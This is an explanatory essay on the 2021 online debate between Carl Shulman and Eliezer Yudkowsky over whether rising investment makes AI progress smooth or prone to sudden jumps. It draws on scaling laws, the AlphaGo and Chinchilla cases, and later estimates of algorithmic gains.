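# Does rising investment make AI progress continuous? The 2021 exchange between Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky

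## What Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about

On 21 and 22 September 2021, Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in an online chat about whether artificial intelligence (AI) would advance along trends that forecasters can extend or in jumps that take most people by surprise. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Shulman worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Yudkowsky had been debating the question for a week with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Shulman took Christiano's side. Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind also took part. The affiliations come from *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series that includes the chat.

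MIRI (2021) posted the transcript on its blog on 4 December, with copies on LessWrong and two other forums. MIRI deliberately left the logs unedited. The participants talk past each other and drop topics, and Shulman leaves partway through to sleep, so readers have to piece together some of their positions.

### What there is to measure

The debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. In a scheme summarised by AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Christiano uses "slow" for something Bostrom would have called moderate.

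Progress is continuous if it stays near its earlier trend on a stated measure. A jump is a gain on that measure that would have taken years at the earlier rate. Possible measures include training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a method needs less compute to reach a given performance. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. A scaling law relates a model's loss, meaning its prediction error, to its size, data and compute. In the simplest version, loss equals *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to experiments, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion.

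On the second morning Shulman and Yudkowsky worked through an example. Yudkowsky put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $12 million. If somebody spent $120 million on a successor two years later, and better algorithms and lower costs contributed another factor of four, the successor would have 40 times as much "oomph", as Yudkowsky put it. Shulman pointed to an OpenAI estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months, which works out to a factor of about 2.8 over two years. Yudkowsky revised his figure to 30, presumably by multiplying 2.8 by the tenfold increase in spending.

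Shulman proposed feeding that number into the published scaling law. Yudkowsky thought the benchmark results might well follow the predicted trend without GPT-4 seeming much smarter in conversation. He wrote that he had seen this happen with computers, where people kept finding versions of Moore's law that looked steady even though home computers got much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020. Shulman answered that people's impressions of how much sense a model makes correlate well with the benchmarks. Because scaling laws had held over eight or nine factors of ten, he was fairly sure they would hold over the next couple, but not over ten more.

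### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's picture

In a 2018 essay, Christiano had proposed a test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output will double over a full four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in living memory. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

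The test is rough. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail it, because AI may hardly affect total output until it is about to dominate. In an invented example, the AI-driven part of the economy starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stands still. With the rest set at 1, total yearly output is 1.001, 1.01, 1.1, 2 and 11. Output first doubles within a single year at around the third year, with no four-year doubling before that, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout.

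Yudkowsky expected the test to fail for a different reason. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano log of 14 and 15 September, he gave his main forecast as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He argued that world output is the sum of so many things, with so many bottlenecks and rules, that early AI is unlikely to change its course much. He also thought an AGI could bypass the human economy altogether.

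Yudkowsky also denied that a design with 95% of the technology should have anything like 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but don't build spaceships. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but keeps growing if each is 1.001 times the size. Christiano answered that an AI able to improve itself explosively in a month would come years before one able to do it in a day.

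Shah tried to reframe the dispute on 22 September. In his account, both sides extend trends to get a first answer, and both accept that choosing a trend takes judgement and that trends can break for foreseeable reasons. For instance, investment in AI can't keep doubling every few months, so a forecaster has to model it separately.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what produces impact on the world. According to Shah, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares believe in a single underlying driver, which might be called general cognition. In this view, humans have it, while rats, dogs and chimpanzees do not. AI will make the same "zero-to-one transition", going directly from not having it to having it at or above the human level. Christiano thinks that either there is no such driver or the transition comes well before human-level ability. In his view, there are only increasingly general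 heuristics (rules of thumb that work across many problems), which have correspondingly more impact.

Shah added that, if this is right, the two have almost nothing to bet on, because they agree about nearly everything until the transition happens. That seems slightly too strong. The evening before, Yudkowsky had asked for early signs that the world was an "Eliezerverse", which behaves as he expects, rather than a "Paulverse", which behaves as Christiano expects. Shulman suggested huge kinks in the loss curves for programming or competition mathematics, if they came from a local discovery rather than larger inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view, though he did not predict them within three years.

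Cotra now understood Yudkowsky to mean that the decisive change in brains came somewhere between the dinosaurs and some early primate or bird, after which larger brains became advantageous. She asked why, in that case, the matching step in AI could not have been the invention of neural networks in the 1960s, or of the standard method for training them in the 1980s. Nobody replied directly in the log.

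### Economic value before AGI

Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains are much heavier than human ones, are not generally intelligent. In his first long message, on 21 September, Shulman replied that 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, apparently to control the trunk, and that the human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. He leaned towards the idea that intelligence comes largely from scale, "although it's not cleanly and conclusively shown".

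Shulman thought Christiano was right about progress curves. He wrote that hardware and software had both improved quite continuously and at a similar pace, and that software had not made ten years of gains in a single year. Software progress looked even smoother, he wrote, on the measures that larger markets and industries use.

In the same message, Shulman disputed a prediction Yudkowsky had made earlier that day, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, that most of what early AI could offer would be shut out of the economy. Yudkowsky wrote that there might be a strange few months or years with "half-genius systems running around", but that nobody would let them build houses. Shulman did not believe that regulation could hold back all large economic gains, and he went through the US economy sector by sector.

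| Sector | Shulman's figure | Why rules would not stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | The law already allows robotic factories, and new plants can go to friendlier jurisdictions |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | There is room for AI in sales and management |
| Restaurants, grocery stores, hotels | About $1 trillion | Rules mostly allow AI to take orders and track stock, work worth hundreds of billions |
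| Software | Close to $500 billion | Almost no rules govern how firms write it |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Regulation is light; the software for robots is the limit |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Many regulators want self-driving cars with humanlike accident rates |
| Construction | Hundreds of billions | Builders can do the permitted work more efficiently |

He added that even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could mechanically pass on a machine's advice. He thought large numbers of very capable chatbots doing all this work, including selling things and coaching manual workers, would be enough to more than double output. That was after allowing for cost disease, the tendency of whatever machines cannot speed up to take a growing share of spending.

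Most of these figures are the sizes of sectors, not estimates of what AI would add. But they do show that lightly regulated work is a large part of the economy, which is what Shulman needed to counter the claim that regulation blocks everything. The doubling of output is his own judgement, and he immediately qualified it. AI that capable would also be extremely valuable for AI research, so much of it would be used there. Before that point, the weaknesses that kept AI from fully automating research would also limit it in other sectors. The boom he described therefore has to happen after AI is no longer too weak to do much, but before it is used mostly to improve AI.

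Yudkowsky replied that this style of forecasting gets a lot wrong when applied to the recent past, and gave Covid vaccines as an example. If he had reasoned this way in early 2020, he wrote, he would have noted how many regulatory regimes the world contains and concluded that some country would surely let companies build vaccine factories well before American approval. He would have expected rich individuals, or a few governments such as Israel's, to pay high prices for the first doses and produce evidence that the vaccine worked, after which other regulators would give way.

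Shulman objected that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of sectors, and that Yudkowsky's story required regulators to improve on their normal conduct even more than they had. He admitted to losing an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic, and said he had correctly bet on record speed for the vaccines. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* recalled that an influenza vaccine had come faster in 1957, and another replied that the record stands if one excludes influenza. Shulman's objection is a good one for software or warehouses, where firms need little permission to use AI, but it is weaker for driving, where they do need permission.

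Yudkowsky then asked where the disasters were in Shulman's list, which he compared to a recipe of cheerful ingredients that "doesn't say how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He wanted one concrete, typical scenario with the sort of failures that fill history books. Shulman replied that past figures for output and AI progress already include "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", so extrapolating from them accounts for the mistakes. For example, companies had failed to scale up neural networks as far as they could afford over the previous decade. Yudkowsky added that nobody had built new cities with fences and electronic gates, where cars that drive themselves 99% well could already run. Shulman wrote that AI would still be a lot bigger even after a "historically typical haircut".

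This works for trends that Shulman expected to continue, such as progress in AI itself. It works less well for output, where Yudkowsky, as he pointed out, was forecasting business as usual and Shulman was forecasting a break. The ordinary growth record alone cannot show how much to subtract from an unprecedented boom.

Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed a few cases without reaching agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that Amazon could not ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fell tenfold. Shulman replied that Amazon had raised sales faster than it had cut logistics costs and still had plenty of market share to take, though share taken from other shops adds little to total output. Yudkowsky suggested translation as a place to look for a boom, and Shulman valued seamless translation at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, partly because it would ease outsourcing. Yudkowsky would not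 have been shocked to see the technology arrive and spread, but he put no more than even odds on its raising world output much.

### Continuous but not slow

Yudkowsky took the phrase "incredibly powerful tech" as a sign that Shulman thought AGI was a long way off. Shulman denied this and said he expected broadly human-level AGI to lead, in less than a year, to the end of the world or an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. But he argued that "tons of economic value is likely to leak out before that", because AI with weaker general intelligence than a person's would have other advantages, such as vastly more experience. He also expected the economic effect to accelerate, since later systems could help to manage their own introduction.

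A smooth curve can be very steep. Christiano sketched a simplified case in which AI research replaces human research (Christiano and colleagues). AI output doubles once a year while people drive the progress, and after AI takes over, the next doublings take six months, then three. If the times keep halving, the sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12 months, so all the later doublings fit within one year, yet no step departs from the pattern. Yudkowsky allowed for a couple of years of strange and powerful AI before the end; his view "permits but does not mandate" them. He and Shulman disagreed largely over whether to count on those years and the money in them.

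Over the two days, Shulman made several remarks that suggest spending makes progress smooth, but he never combined them into a single argument. He noted that the country that built nuclear weapons was the biggest spender, and that DeepMind had enormously increased the money behind Go software before its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. He expected purchases of AI chips to keep growing at enormous rates, and spending on larger models to keep rising. He also commented that progress looks smoother in bigger markets. These remarks can be combined into a case, but that case is a reconstruction. Christiano had made the argument explicitly a week earlier in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He said that things are easier to improve when few people have spent money on them, and that by the time AGI is near, people will be spending "a boatload of money" on all the relevant technologies.

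## How spending can smooth progress or cause a jump

Training compute depends on how much money a developer spends and how many operations each dollar buys. Effective compute is therefore the product of three things:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In Shulman and Yudkowsky's two-year example, spending rises tenfold and algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8-fold, for a combined factor of about 28, which Yudkowsky put at 30.

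This calculation leaves out the middle term. Yudkowsky's original factor of four covered both lower costs and better algorithms, but the 2.8 that replaced it covers only algorithms. If a dollar bought about 40% more operations after two years, the total would return to 40. Shulman also thought the 16-month doubling time was "probably a bit low", since people had not tried very hard to use hardware efficiently in the earlier years. Presumably he meant that later gains would come more slowly. Either way, most of the growth comes from higher spending. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the tenfold rise in spending accounts for 69% of the 28-fold total.

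### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a new idea multiplies it by *m* at once. The trend would have taken *t* years to produce the same gain, where *g*^*t* = *m*, so *t* = ln(*m*)/ln(*g*). This formula isn't in the chats, but it follows from the definition of a jump.

| Yearly growth (*g*) | What could produce it | Fourfold idea | Tenfold idea |
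|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Flat spending, with efficiency doubling every 16 months | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 2 | Any mix that doubles effective compute each year | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| 5.3 | The GPT-3 example (28-fold in two years) | 0.83 years | 1.4 years |
| 12 | Spending and efficiency both triple, and a dollar buys a third more operations | 0.56 years | 0.93 years |

An idea that cuts the compute needed by a factor of four saves the same share of compute in every row, but it looks smaller when budgets are growing fast, because ordinary progress would soon have delivered the same gain. A spending boom can therefore make good ideas hard to see on a plot of performance against time, and the same ideas would stand out if spending levelled off. In the Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky log of 20 and 21 September, Cotra proposed looking for breaks in the relation between model size and performance,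 which avoids this problem. Christiano agreed that any big break there would be significant evidence.

A sudden rise in spending can be converted into years in the same way. A developer that spends a hundred times as much as its rivals gains 6.6 years on a trend that doubles annually, and 2.8 years at the pace of the GPT-3 example. When Yudkowsky asked whether any metric captured the change people had felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Christiano pointed out that "spending 100x more is a lot more money".

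### Large budgets and fast-growing budgets

Christiano's claim that well-funded technologies improve smoothly is about the level of spending. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the log of 22 to 24 September, he wrote that a group that is big relative to earlier efforts can make giant improvements. A small group might also do so through luck or by being much smarter than everyone else, but this becomes less likely as the field grows. He expected all experiments in a mature field to run close to the limit of what was feasible, so somebody with a new method could not afford to make it ten times bigger, "unlike today when we are scaling up spending so fast".

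That last remark is a large concession about the near term, because while budgets are growing fast from a low base, somebody can still outspend everyone who came before. Christiano thought the sums involved would end this. Spending a hundred times more is easy when it means spending $1 million and a bit hard when it means $100 million. When it means $10 billion, he wrote, it won't happen "except on the most important tasks". But AGI would presumably be one of those tasks, so the size of the sums may not prevent such a jump in spending on it. Shulman also thought that spending on model size would rise more slowly than it had when models cost less than $1 million.

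In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on hardware R&D. He expected trillions by the time AI was automating its own research, so a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already invested that much. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. High spending therefore does not guarantee smooth progress if the increase is sudden.

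Ideas can also set off surges of spending. Yudkowsky suggested that an exciting result might lead a company's board to put $100 million into scaling up one AI, and that earlier, slightly worse systems would not have had this effect. Suppose the idea multiplies effective compute by four and the company then spends 100 times as much on it. The idea alone would equal ten months of progress at the pace of the GPT-3 example. With the extra spending, effective compute rises 400-fold, which equals 3.6 years of progress at that pace, and more than three quarters of the jump (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the money.

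Yudkowsky's main objection was that investors might not fund the path that leads to AGI. In follow-up comments on 15 September, he borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", something people could find out but few know. He thought Christiano was assuming that there would be no such secret about AGI, because many investors would already know which path led there and would be paying for every promising step along it. If there were a secret, somebody could spend $1 billion on the crucial path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even in an industry worth trillions. Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might turn out to lie where investment was already heavy, but he wanted to know how Christiano could be confident of it.

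Christiano replied to this on 23 September, in Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, with two beliefs. It generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology. And when the returns are bigger, more people work on the problem, which he considered slightly less certain. Yudkowsky accepted that things often take a lot of work, but said the conclusion needed further premises:

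- that AGI takes something like $100 billion;
- that several parties will have invested $10 billion first;
- that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit, because scaling is smooth and has no really large thresholds.

He added that some achievements take 20 or 200 people, and that teams of core researchers often don't work well above about 50.

The two views differ on these premises. Christiano's case is strong if the methods that lead to AGI are the ones companies already sell, since firms then have good reason to fund them early. He thought this likely, because "it's all the same stuff". If the crucial method is an obscure one, total spending on AI is weak evidence of how much effort is going into that method.

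A company can stay ahead even when its competitors invest heavily. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which held an advantage although its competitors were investing billions. Christiano agreed that a company could still pull ahead when others invest hundreds of billions, but thought it would be hard. In October, Shulman made a rough estimate from data on market shares and the lead times of past innovations. He expected the leaders to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. At the growth rates in the table above, a lead of a year or two could mean a large difference in effective compute.

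### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The participants kept coming back to Go, where progress did jump, and disagreed about the cause. Christiano first measured progress in stones, the unit Go players use for handicaps. He wrote that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 (Christiano and colleagues). The version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, so it was roughly on trend. DeepMind's best later system added about eight more stones. Christiano granted that, after allowing for the extra computing power, DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competitors.

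Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had searched through the past until they found a measure that "made things look predictable again". The obvious choice, he wrote, was Elo, a rating system in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed amount of Elo, 230 points in DeepMind's conversion, and he redid the calculation:

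1. Before DeepMind, programs gained about 200 Elo a year.
2. AlphaZero stood about 3,200 Elo above the system of 2012. (The paper Christiano linked describes AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor.)
3. 3,200 divided by 200 is 16 years of progress. About five years had passed, which left the program 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. At least two of those years came from more powerful hardware during play, and programs that play against themselves produce inflated ratings at the top. That brought the estimate down to between seven and nine years.

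In a later edit, Christiano settled on ten years as his best guess, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5".

So his estimate doubled from five years to ten within a few hours, which shows how rough it was. The change of unit had little effect, since twelve or thirteen stones at 230 points each come to between 2,800 and 3,000 Elo, not far from 3,200. The estimate rose mostly because he changed how much he subtracted for hardware and other distortions. But AlphaZero was a jump on any of these figures, and Christiano did not deny it.

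He attributed it to the change in spending. In the debate of 14 September, he wrote that "pulling an AlphaGo" is what happens when a large lab takes over a problem where the best results used to come from an individual programmer. To predict the size of such a jump, he would want to know how Elo depends on research spending. This explanation is plausible and fits his view that neglected problems are the easiest to improve. But neither he nor Yudkowsky gave a budget for DeepMind's Go programs or for the earlier ones, so they could not check how much of the ten years was due to spending. Yudkowsky also pointed out that other companies had been investing billions in "Better Software", and that this had not made AlphaGo any less surprising. No other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build a similar system.

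The dispute over hindsight is harder to settle. Yudkowsky wrote that people can always describe the past as normal and predictable, and he did not remember people in the field saying a year in advance that they would challenge the professionals. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014. Shulman had better evidence, because he had bet on AlphaGo to win that match. He wrote that the analysis of the earlier Go trend was a big part of his reason, and that the rest came from extrapolating from the version that beat Fan Hui and from his view of how DeepMind decided when to try a match.

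Shulman deserves credit for this bet because he made it in advance, without the benefit of hindsight. However, Yudkowsky said that most of his own shock had come from the news of the win against Fan Hui, which came before Shulman's bet. Shulman's success suggests that trends are useful for predicting how fast a new, well-funded project will improve, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have used them to predict that the project would appear.

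### The atomic bomb

Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what looked plausible for AI, a case where somebody can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. He first said that the United States had been practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons, and that the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had taken a large fraction of those resources. Within minutes he corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35% of global spending on munitions, and the project for a couple of percent of the total.

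The correction weakens the argument from outspending. A small part of the military budget produced one of the largest jumps on record, and the rest of the budget did not smooth it. Shulman's version holds up better. He wrote that the richest country could afford to put more into many different bets, and that other powers could have bet more on nuclear weapons but didn't. He added that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

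Yudkowsky pointed out that the choice of measure could make the jump disappear. Destruction per bomb jumped with the atomic bomb, but he suggested that destruction per dollar across the whole weapons industry might have followed its usual trend.

### Bridges, ships and the Wright Flyer

Individual cases like these don't show how often jumps happen. The research group AI Impacts had tried to find out by looking for big jumps in data on many technologies, including ship sizes and bridge lengths. Shulman described nuclear weapons as an extremely unusual case. He had already believed that jumps were rare, and the data made him more confident.

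On 22 September Shulman explained that he thought such data bore on AI because he inferred from them that new ideas are "not so concentrated and lumpy" that the law of large numbers fails when thousands or millions of people contribute. He did not give the mathematics, but the standard result is that if *n* people make independent contributions of similar size, the random variation in the total, as a share of the total, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Going from 100 contributors to 10,000 therefore cuts this relative variation by a factor of ten. Spending can thus smooth progress in a second way, because a larger budget pays for more people trying more things.

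Shulman concluded that an algorithm that suddenly gave AGI, with no cruder predecessors, would be a "separate, additional miracle" arriving just as AI was beginning to speed up its own development. He still expected progress to accelerate wildly at that time, but he thought AI's help in improving hardware and software, along with a huge increase in spending, was enough to cause this.

The calculation depends on the contributions being of similar size. If one idea can be worth more than all the others combined, adding thousands of ordinary ones does little to steady the total. Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a related objection. He said that whether human-level scientific reasoning can be done by an algorithm that needs little compute is a fact about the physical world, and he did not see what it had to do with the history of bridges. Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He imagined somebody at the time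 of the first humans trying to judge what the new species might do by measuring how high various animals fly.

Cotra thought this misread the study. She took it to measure how often somebody finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology people are already putting great resources into improving. AI and bridges need nothing else in common for the comparison to hold. Her reading is better for an argument about investment, though it narrows what the data can show. The data cannot show whether people are working hard on the relevant part of AI.

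Shah suggested starting from the historical record. If one technology in 20 had made a certain kind of jump, he would give the next one about a 5% chance of doing so and adjust that if he learned something specific about it. He did not yet see anything about AI that called for a large adjustment. Bensinger thought the human example already did, because general intelligence had taken over the world once. He compared consulting the base rate for all technologies to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

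Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. As he put it, "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." The brothers had built earlier prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody could have predicted the change from the world's total spending on transport, because hardly any of that money was going into flying machines.

Christiano answered that the Flyer didn't matter much when it first flew. Aeroplanes had to get far better before they were important, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. He thought this was also why so few people had been working on the problem. Cotra added that Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody had been trying to increase the height flown, so a jump there was not surprising.

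This is a good reply for aeroplanes, but Bensinger objected that how bad a prototype is depends on the physics of the technology. The first nuclear weapons were crude by later standards but could still destroy cities. An early AGI could likewise be clumsy compared with its successors but far more capable than any AI before it.

By the end of the discussion, Soares thought the two sides disagreed about where AI stood in this story. In the Paulverse, AI already had its Wright Flyer in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the remaining work was to slowly turn it into the equivalent of a commercial airliner. In the Eliezerverse, AI still lacked large insights, and progress would be fast once somebody found them.

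## How large a jump one new idea can make

On 24 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that reaching AGI would take new insights, "at least one more big one, maybe 2-4 big ones" (log in Christiano and colleagues). He did not expect anyone to get there just by enlarging existing networks, which he called "Stack More Layers", or by collecting many shallow ideas.

He thought that more training with any one technique eventually stops helping, and that somebody then has to find a new technique before it helps again. So he expected the trend for any one technique to break down sooner or later. But he expected trends spanning many techniques to break upward occasionally, when somebody came up with an algorithm on the level of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3.

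A run of larger and better models would not refute this. Yudkowsky imagined an impressive model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and people treating it as a triumph for scaling. But techniques would have improved over the same years, he wrote, and the news would look similar in a world where "it's 60% algorithms and 40% params". Shulman pointed out that the scaling-law experiments had kept the network design fixed, and that the forecast of GPT-3's performance relied on those experiments. Yudkowsky did count GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view.

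The two sides also disagreed about what a big insight looks like. Christiano asked whether the transformer was one, and Yudkowsky found it hard to say. His own example was the discovery of how to train networks with many layers without the training signal exploding or dying out. Christiano thought this was a lot of small insights, mostly developed in different places. Yudkowsky granted that the insight had taken time to prove useful, and that the inventions that extended it had not given their inventors huge jumps in capability, with the possible exception of the transformer. The example is awkward for him because it suggests that even a very important idea can take effect gradually.

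Cotra noticed that if ideas as big as the transformer were enough for AGI, she and Yudkowsky might not disagree. Past trends in software already include such ideas, so extending the trends allows for more of them. The dispute is about much larger ideas.

### Shulman's penalty for coincidence

Shulman did not rule out such an idea, but he called it a "separate, additional miracle" because such leaps are rare and this one would have to happen while AI was speeding up its own development. He allowed that milestones are disproportionately likely to come during unusually easy stretches of research, such as when neural networks moved onto graphics chips, but he thought most would still come at other times. He noted that AI systems were already mastering a good deal of language and mathematics with far less computing power than a human brain, and that they had passed human ability in one field after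 another over decades.

The timing part of this argument is weaker than the part about size. If the leap is what makes AI good enough to do AI research, the two events coincide because one causes the other, so the timing doesn't make the scenario any less likely. But large leaps are still rare, and Yudkowsky still has to explain why AI should be an exception.

Bensinger objected to treating the rarity of past jumps as evidence about AI, because the existence of a powerful algorithm does not depend on the history of ships and bridges. He considered two ways the record might still be relevant. It might show that people are biased towards expecting jumps, though he doubted that a bias alone could justify so much confidence. Or it might show that the world's principles are hard to find and exploit, since otherwise there would have been more great breakthroughs everywhere. Richard Ngo, another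 participant, endorsed the second idea and added that the record also reflects how competitive innovation is. These connections give a reason to start out sceptical of a leap in AI, but they are loose enough that direct evidence about intelligence should be able to outweigh them.

### Evidence from brains

The most direct evidence available in 2021 came from animal brains. Shulman drew on the work of Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts their neurons. Brain mass grows roughly as *n*^1.6 in rodents and *n*^1.1 in primates, where *n* is the number of neurons. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent's brain would be about 40 times heavier, but a primate's only about 13 times. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76, yet the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex. Signals also travel shorter distances in denser brains.

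Shulman took this as a sign that primates had better hardware, which left less need to assume better software. On this account, primates evolved an efficient way to add neurons, and the human lineage added many of them. He suggested that other large animals had less to gain from doing the same. A grazing animal, or one without hands, might get only a tenth to a quarter as much benefit from being smarter.

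Shulman wrote that the explanations he had investigated were "still not fully satisfying". Among people, brain volume correlates with measured cognitive ability at about 0.3 to 0.4, so it explains only 9% to 16% of the variation. The rest might come from harmful mutations, curiosity, the length of childhood or how people direct their attention, and some of those look more like software than hardware.

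Even a firm result from the brain data would not have settled the matter for Yudkowsky. When Cotra remarked that he now seemed open to the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in brain size, he answered that the Wright Flyer didn't need completely new materials to be the first thing that flew. By that reasoning, an AGI could be built from familiar parts and still surprise everyone. His position is consistent, but it means that the brain data can hardly count as evidence against it.

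### Christiano's factor of four

Christiano made a prediction that was easier to check. He wrote that the size of jump that would surprise him was shrinking, and that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on compute. By an innovation he meant something that took little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem. If a hundred startups had $10 billion between them and one with $100 million found a tenfold improvement, that would count.

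Christiano at first dismissed the transformer as too small an advance to matter. Earlier language networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), process text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once. When Yudkowsky asked whether it would have passed the test in 2017, Christiano looked up the original paper and read off a gain of about 100 times for translation from English to German and about 10 times for English to French. He said that gains this large were evidence against the Paulverse, but he kept his forecast.

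His readings are rough. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the larger transformer beat every earlier English–German result by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, after training for three and a half days on eight chips. For English–French, the paper reports that it used less than a quarter of the previous best model's training compute, which is a weaker claim than a tenfold reduction. Some of the English–German results it beat came from ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained models and so use a lot of compute for a modest gain. Yudkowsky suggested that somebody should check the surprising number, and Christiano agreed.

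The first demonstration of a new idea might work only slightly better than the old method, but a couple of years later the idea might be four or ten times as efficient. Yudkowsky was not sure how Christiano would score that case under the test.

### What later experiments measured

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer behaves much like this. They asked how much compute an old method needs to match a new one, and let the answer vary with the size of the training run. They first took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

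The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The part of the loss above the floor that no model can get below fell as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. The researchers estimated that it was roughly 77 times for the training runs of 2017. Older and newer transformers had nearly the same exponent, so later refinements gave about the same gain at every size.

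Extending these lines to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gave a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. The switch to an early transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a correction known as Chinchilla accounted for a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88% of the total.

Chinchilla is a good test of Christiano's claim because it came in 2022, after he had made it. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use,

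loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data. Neglecting either one leaves its term large. OpenAI's scaling law of 2020, the one Shulman had proposed using to forecast GPT-4, recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla rule raises both by about 3.2 times. How much this saves depends heavily on the size of the run, as the formula in the paper shows:

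| Training compute (operations) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 times |
| 10^23 | 7 times |
| 10^24 | 18 times |

So the correction is just under Christiano's limit at the paper's reference point and well over it for larger runs. The calculation assumes that developers had been following the old rule, which is unclear for many models. It is also debatable whether Chinchilla was a cheap bright idea. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the mistake lasted for years partly because it hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required paying for many very large runs.

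Reasoning training is a stronger candidate. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first such model, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, would have needed about 9 times as much compute in its main training to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, within a range from 1 to 100.

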